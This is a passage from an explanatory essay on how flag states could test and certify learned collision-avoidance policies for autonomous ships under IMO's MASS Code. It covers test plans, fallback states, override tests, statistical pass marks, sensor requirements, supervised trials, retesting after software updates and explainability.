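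The second step gives an evaluator the most influence, because the flag state approves the test plan before the tests begin. Among other things, the plan should consider unexpected inputs, badly timed inputs, reactions to faults and the vessel's fallback states. It is also the natural place to set the thresholds in the formulas, the number of runs and the pass mark. An applicant who can choose these after seeing the results can make a weak policy look acceptable. Simulation can supply part of the evidence, but under the Code it should not replace full-scale testing.

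A ship can start operating before final approval with a provisional certificate. The flag state may issue one after the individual systems have passed their tests and it has accepted any simulation results. The certificate specifies the period and area of the trial. The Code also calls for extra precautions during tests, such as operating in a different mode from the final design. A ship meant to sail without a crew can therefore begin with officers on the bridge.

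IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records that some delegates at the May session were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these certificates, and asked for the text to specify which. The adopted text gives the task to "the Administration", the SOLAS term for the flag state. But the resolution that accompanies the Code leaves room for governments to require additional safety measures in their own waters, so a certificate alone may not be enough for a ship to enter a foreign port.

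### What the Code requires of collision avoidance

An autonomous ship must comply with the COLREGs and has no privilege over conventional ships. A developer therefore cannot argue that other vessels have to keep clear because nobody is on board, and the ship must perform both the stand-on and give-way roles.

The Code adds three expectations for an autonomous navigation system:

- decisions to change course or speed are timely and within safe operating limits;
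- any avoiding action follows from an assessment of the risk;
- the action does not create another situation with intolerable risk for the ship, other ships or the marine environment.

The Code sets no minimum passing distance, compliance rate or number of test encounters. The overall standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", and the applicant agrees the detailed criteria with the flag state.

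This makes some sense for a code that has to cover both small coasters and large tankers, but two flag states could approve the same policy on very different evidence. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that regulators need clear, measurable safety thresholds to certify AI-driven systems. Until a regulator sets them, the ship is in effect held to the thresholds in the applicant's own formulas.

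### Limits, fallback and override

The Code uses two sets of operating limits. An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which one system works as intended. The operational envelope describes what the whole ship can do safely.

Suppose a ship's cameras need two nautical miles of visibility and fog reduces it to one, which puts the cameras outside their ODD. If the ship can continue safely on radar at a lower speed, it is in a degraded state but still within its envelope. If not, it has to enter a predefined fallback state. A contingency plan takes over if the ship goes beyond what the fallback state can handle.

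Each system should be able to detect whether it is inside its ODD. A policy like the one Müller and colleagues trained cannot do this alone, because its eleven inputs do not include visibility, wind or a third ship. Separate software has to monitor those conditions. An evaluator can test that software by crossing each ODD limit both gradually and suddenly, for example with slowly thickening fog and a third ship that appears from behind an island.

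The fallback response should be testable and should avoid harm to people, other ships and infrastructure. The risk assessment may call for more than one independent fallback. A fallback state should not itself create an intolerable risk, as stopping in a traffic lane easily could. The evaluator should therefore start some test encounters with the ship already in each fallback state, including encounters in which the other vessel never notices the ship.

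An override has to be simple, immediate and independent of the systems it controls. One good test is to crash the policy's computer in the middle of an encounter and then try to take over. The Code also calls for operators to have "ample time" to understand the situation and assume control, which is one of the undefined phrases in the COLREGs.

A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times, on board or ashore. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, found a contradiction in a late draft of the Code. The draft defined autonomous functions as working without human intervention but also required human oversight of them, so she questioned whether a completely autonomous function could exist in practice. The adopted text keeps both provisions. An application therefore needs evidence that operators can take over in time, as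 well as test results for the policy.

### The timetable for binding rules

The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version of the Code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption, which it may revisit (IMO, 2026).

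Before then, governments will collect evidence in an "experience-building phase". The working group had no time to discuss a framework for this phase in May, so the task passed to the committee's next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) schedules that session for 14 to 18 December 2026.

The group's draft tasks include a reporting template and specifications for a data repository. The choice of data fields may matter most to evaluators. Besides operating hours and accidents, the template would need to record how many encounters triggered each rule, every operator takeover and the exact software version.

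### How safe is a conventional ship?

A standard based on conventional ships needs a figure for how safe those ships are, but the available statistics don't measure the same thing as tests of a policy. Accident records list casualties but rarely include the encounters that crews handled correctly.

*Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) reports the commonly cited figure that 54.2% of the marine casualties and incidents investigated in the EU and the wider European Economic Area between 2015 and 2024 involved at least one human action. This is a share of investigated cases, not a collision rate. It also leaves out the accidents that crews prevented, so it does not mean that removing the crew would prevent half of all accidents. The same paper notes that the remaining accidents could be more severe without a crew to contain the damage.

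Risk assessments submitted to IMO in the 2000s estimated very roughly one collision per 100 ship-years for large merchant ships. The rate depends heavily on the type of ship and on whether minor contacts count. If the rate is one per 100, an operator would need about 300 ship-years without a collision to show with 95% confidence that an autonomous fleet collides no more often.

The Coast Guard's six uncrewed vessels on the Great Lakes accumulated at most four vessel-years in their 2026 season. Even if none had a collision, that would support only an upper bound of about 0.75 collisions per vessel-year. At that pace, reaching 300 vessel-years would take 75 seasons.

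Simulation can produce enough encounters to compare a policy with crewed ships if collisions are counted per encounter. Models of crewed traffic commonly assume that about one in 10,000 pairs of ships on a collision course collides. Supporting the claim that a policy collides no more often than that takes about 30,000 collision-free encounters, which a fast simulator can run.

But the traffic models count an encounter only when the ships' hulls would touch if neither crew acted. Müller and colleagues' formula also counts ships that would pass 1,500 metres apart, most of which would be in no danger even if neither crew acted. One collision in 10,000 of those encounters would therefore be a worse record than that of crewed ships. The result also depends on how the simulated target ship behaves. In reality, either crew can usually prevent a collision, so a target that never reacts makes the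 policy look worse than it would be at sea, and one that always reacts makes it look better.

A fairer comparison would put licensed officers in a bridge simulator, give them the same encounters as the policy and score both with the same formulas. Telling a 90% compliance rate from a 95% one would take about 435 encounters each for the officers and the policy (at 5% significance and 80% power). At 20 minutes per encounter, the officers would need 145 hours, which is feasible for a developer who wants to put a ship to sea. The officers would know they were being tested, so they would probably comply somewhat more often than crews do at sea. AIS tracks avoid that problem, but an analyst would have to leave out those in which no rule applied.

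### From a tolerable collision rate to a pass mark

A flag state that accepts some rate of collisions can convert it into a pass mark for rule compliance:

permitted violation rate = tolerable collisions per year / (encounters per year × chance that a violation ends in a collision)

Suppose that the tolerable rate is 0.01 collisions per year, that the ship has to give way 1,000 times a year, and that one violation in 100 leads to a collision. The last two figures are invented. The permitted violation rate is then

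0.01 / (1,000 × 0.01) = 0.001

or one violation in 1,000 encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 encounters without a violation.

The chance that a violation ends in a collision is the least reliable number in the calculation. It also depends on the kind of violation. A ship that turns 18° instead of 20° is in much less danger than one that never turns. An evaluator can estimate that chance separately for each kind of violation by restarting the simulation from the moment it occurs, with target ships that react after various delays or not at all.

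### Deriving requirements for the sensors

The pass mark also depends on how accurately the ship perceives other vessels. In *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* (2025), Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues at DNV and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology proposed a way to derive sensor requirements from collision-avoidance performance. They added increasing errors to a collision-avoidance system's information about the target ship and measured how the system's performance declined.

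The system was a hand-designed planner, not a learned policy. It steered a simulated ferry in calm, open water while one target sailed straight ahead. The researchers added random errors to the target's detected position and ran 1,000 simulations for each size of error. They recorded the distance at closest approach and the number of course changes over 10°.

| | Head-on | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
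| Average closest approach, no error | 374 m | 358 m |
| Average closest approach, with error | About 365 m (standard deviation above 15 m) | About 330 m (standard deviation of 8 m or more) |
| Course changes above 10°, no error | About 3 | About 7 |

A regulator could turn these curves into a sensor requirement by deciding how much clearance the ship may lose. If the average closest approach may shrink by at most 10 metres, the head-on case passes even when sensor errors have a standard deviation above 15 metres, because the ship loses only about nine metres of clearance. In the crossing case, it loses about 28 metres when the standard deviation is eight metres, so the sensors would need a standard deviation below eight metres to pass both cases.

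The 10-metre allowance is hypothetical, as Løvoll and colleagues do not set a concrete requirement. They describe their simulator, performance measures and error model as simple. An average can also hide the runs that matter most, so a regulator would do better to set a limit for the closest 1 in 1,000 passes. Constant errors, such as those from a misaligned radar, need separate tests because a tracker cannot average them out.

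Better sensors cannot fix the planner's repeated course changes. Even with perfect information, it made about seven sizeable ones in a crossing, although Rule 8 calls for action that other ships can easily recognise. Løvoll and colleagues think this probably reflects a weakness of the algorithm. An evaluator should therefore check performance with perfect sensors first, because a sensor requirement is of little use for a system that fails even without sensor error.

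The method should transfer well to learned policies because it needs only the policy's inputs and outputs. However, the resulting requirement applies only to the network tested, since a retrained version or one with a new safety layer may react differently to the same errors.

### One policy, three possible decisions

A developer seeks permission to operate a small cargo vessel with a policy like those that Müller and colleagues trained on counterexamples. When a give-way rule applies, the policy complies in about 90% of random encounters and 72% of adversarial ones. The flag state can refuse, allow a supervised trial in limited waters or ask for more tests.

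A 10% violation rate should rule out unsupervised operation straight away. At that rate, a vessel that has to give way ten times a day would break a rule about once a day. The rate is also a hundred times the pass mark in the invented example above. Even a supervisor who caught 95% of the violations would leave it at five times the pass mark.

Whether to permit a supervised trial is harder to decide. Suppose the trial lasts 60 days, with three give-way encounters a day. At a 10% failure rate, the supervisor would have to catch about 18 violations in 180 encounters. If tests have shown only that at least 95% of the supervisor's responses are fast enough, the supervisor could miss about one. If the local traffic resembles the adversarial encounters, the supervisor could miss two or three of about 50 violations. Most misses would not end in a collision, but the trial would expose the crews of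 other ships to that risk without their consent.

The developer would also learn little from the trial at this stage. The policy already fails often in simulation, where finding out why is faster and safer. The published rates are averages over several networks and do not cover stand-on encounters, third ships or sensor errors. On this evidence, the right decision is therefore to test further.

The next tests should score the exact network on each rule separately, with sensor errors and currents included. They should also cover the stand-on role. The time limit should be longer, because the policy reached its goal within 20 minutes in only about 45% of random runs. An evaluator should also sort the failures by type. The table shows how the results could settle the decision.

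| Result of the further tests | Decision |
|---|---|
| The policy often makes no attempt to turn, and the alarm comes too late for an operator to act | Refuse any trial among real traffic |
| Avoidable failures are common in the types of encounter that the proposed waters produce | Refuse, and retrain the policy |
| Most failures are turns slightly below 20° that leave plenty of room, and operators take over in time in every test | Allow a supervised trial |
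| Serious failures occur only in one type of encounter, which the proposed waters rarely produce and a monitor can detect | Allow a supervised trial, with that encounter outside the ODD |
| One rule applied in only a few dozen runs | Test that rule further |
| Two simulators give clearly different failure rates | Find out why before any trial |

A compliance rate of 90% could therefore lead to any of the three decisions. An additional safety layer could also change the decision. A mask like Krasowski and Althoff's, which allows only compliant actions, might reduce the failure rate in two-ship encounters to nearly zero. The evaluator would then need to focus on the mask's assumptions and emergency controller.

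If the flag state allows a trial, the provisional certificate can limit its risk, for example by requiring daylight, an officer at the controls and a limit on nearby traffic. The Code's framework suggests a traffic limit of the form "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles". The certificate should also state what would end the trial early, such as the first violation that the officer failed to catch.

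A stopping rule for the trial could compare the number of takeovers with the simulator's prediction. If the true failure rate is 10%, as predicted, there is only about a 2% chance of 27 or more failures in 180 encounters. That many would suggest that the simulator underestimates the failure rate, and the trial should stop until somebody has found the reason.

### Starting early or waiting

Supporters of early supervised operation can point out that simulators leave out things nobody thought to model. Real crews hesitate, break rules and misread small vessels, and real sensors fail in ways that randomly generated errors do not represent. The experience-building phase also requires ships in operation. A regulator who waits for perfect evidence before permitting them may have little evidence to use when writing the mandatory code.

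The industry seems to be moving towards supervised operation. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president at the classification society ABS, describes a shift from early ideas of fully uncrewed ships to a range of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations.

The main argument for waiting is that human supervision may not be reliable enough. On Lake Erie, a boat ran into NOAA's research vessel while the vessel's remote pilot was watching. A supervisor who sees the policy succeed for weeks may also become slower to react, so supervision could become less effective just as the trial moves into busier waters. At IMO, some delegates argued that the 2030 target should not take precedence over the quality of the rules. Others warned that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee autonomous ships.

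Trials on the water also produce evidence slowly. Løvoll and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to cover enough situations with data from real operations alone, particularly because ships are often built for individual purposes. They favour combining simulation, real tests and separate requirements for each part of the system.

Much of this disagreement is about what the trial is supposed to find out. Early operation is worthwhile when the main remaining doubts concern sensors, weather or the behaviour of other crews, because only trials on real water can resolve them. It is much harder to justify while the policy still fails often in ordinary simulated encounters.

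A developer can also collect data on real encounters by running the policy on a crewed ship, where it receives the real sensor data and logs what it would have done while the officers steer. One hundred ships could collect 300 ship-years of encounters in three years with almost no added risk. This tests the sensors and the policy's first decision in each encounter. It does not test what would have happened next, because the other ships respond to the officers' manoeuvres, not the policy's. That limitation is acceptable at an early stage, and I expect many of the worst failures, such as never ordering a turn, to appear in the log.

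### Retesting after an update

Under the Code, a ship needs an additional survey after major modifications to systems related to autonomous functions. These may include software updates that affect "compatibility, security and stability". It would defeat the purpose of the survey to exempt a retrained network on the grounds that it has the same inputs and outputs as the old one, runs on the same computer, and so affects none of the three. The list of modifications is not exhaustive, and the Code also calls for developers to test software throughout its life and review the concept of operations after any software change.

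Retraining can change a policy's behaviour in encounters unrelated to the reason for the update. The 3,000 encounters that supported a claim about the old network therefore provide almost no statistical evidence about the new one.

A sensible retest would include:

- the old counterexamples and a fresh search against the new network;
- a new random sample large enough to support the original claim;
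- the curves that set the sensor requirements;
- a short set of trials on the water, including override and fallback.

Most of the retesting can run automatically overnight. Trials on the water cost more, and the flag state can decide how many to repeat. Requiring the full set after every small change could encourage developers to delay fixing known faults. It would be better to let them install an urgent fix immediately but restrict the vessel to easier waters until the new version has passed.

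Developers can also reduce the work by keeping the safety layer separate, since a proof like Krasowski and Althoff's remains valid after retraining. A policy that kept learning at sea would be the hardest case, because within hours the network on board would differ from the one that was tested. The simplest solution is to freeze the network, collect the new data and retrain ashore.

### Explaining what the software did

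Under the Code, software should be "transparent and explainable" for all decision-making processes. Relevant personnel should understand the technology well enough for their role, and the methods, data sources and design procedures should be open to audit.

If this means that an engineer must be able to trace each turn to a reason, most neural networks would not comply. Even the small network that Krasowski and Althoff trained has thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to a rule of navigation. If it means that people can audit how the network was trained, reconstruct what it did and predict when it will fail, a learned policy can comply. The Code's emphasis on documentation and appropriate understanding favours the second reading, but a strict flag state could choose the first.

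Reconstructing the policy's decisions is the easier part. The Code calls for at least 30 days of data, detailed enough to restore a complete record of automated decisions. A policy with eleven inputs and two outputs every 15 seconds produces about nine megabytes in that time. A policy that receives images needs far more storage. The log also has to identify the exact network, because an investigator who replays the inputs through a later version may get a different action.

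An investigator can use such a log to test what would have changed the decision. If the ship held its course with a target 40° off the bow, the investigator can move the target to 30°, replay the moment and see whether the ship turns. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) deals with contrastive explanations of this general kind, which show people who supervise autonomous navigation why a system chose one manoeuvre over another.

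A supervisor on watch needs something simpler, such as a display of the track the policy intends to follow, the ship it is avoiding and whether it treats its own ship as the give-way or the stand-on vessel. If the display shows "stand-on" while a ship approaches from starboard, an officer can recognise the mistake before the policy misses its deadline to turn. But the display has to reflect what the policy computes, because a label produced by separate software could show the correct role even when the policy doesn't use it.

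To measure whether an explanation helps, an evaluator can have operators supervise the same encounters with and without it, including some in which the policy is about to fail. A useful explanation leads operators to intervene earlier when the policy is about to fail, without leading them to interrupt more of the correct manoeuvres. An explanation that only increases their trust in the policy could make them miss more failures.
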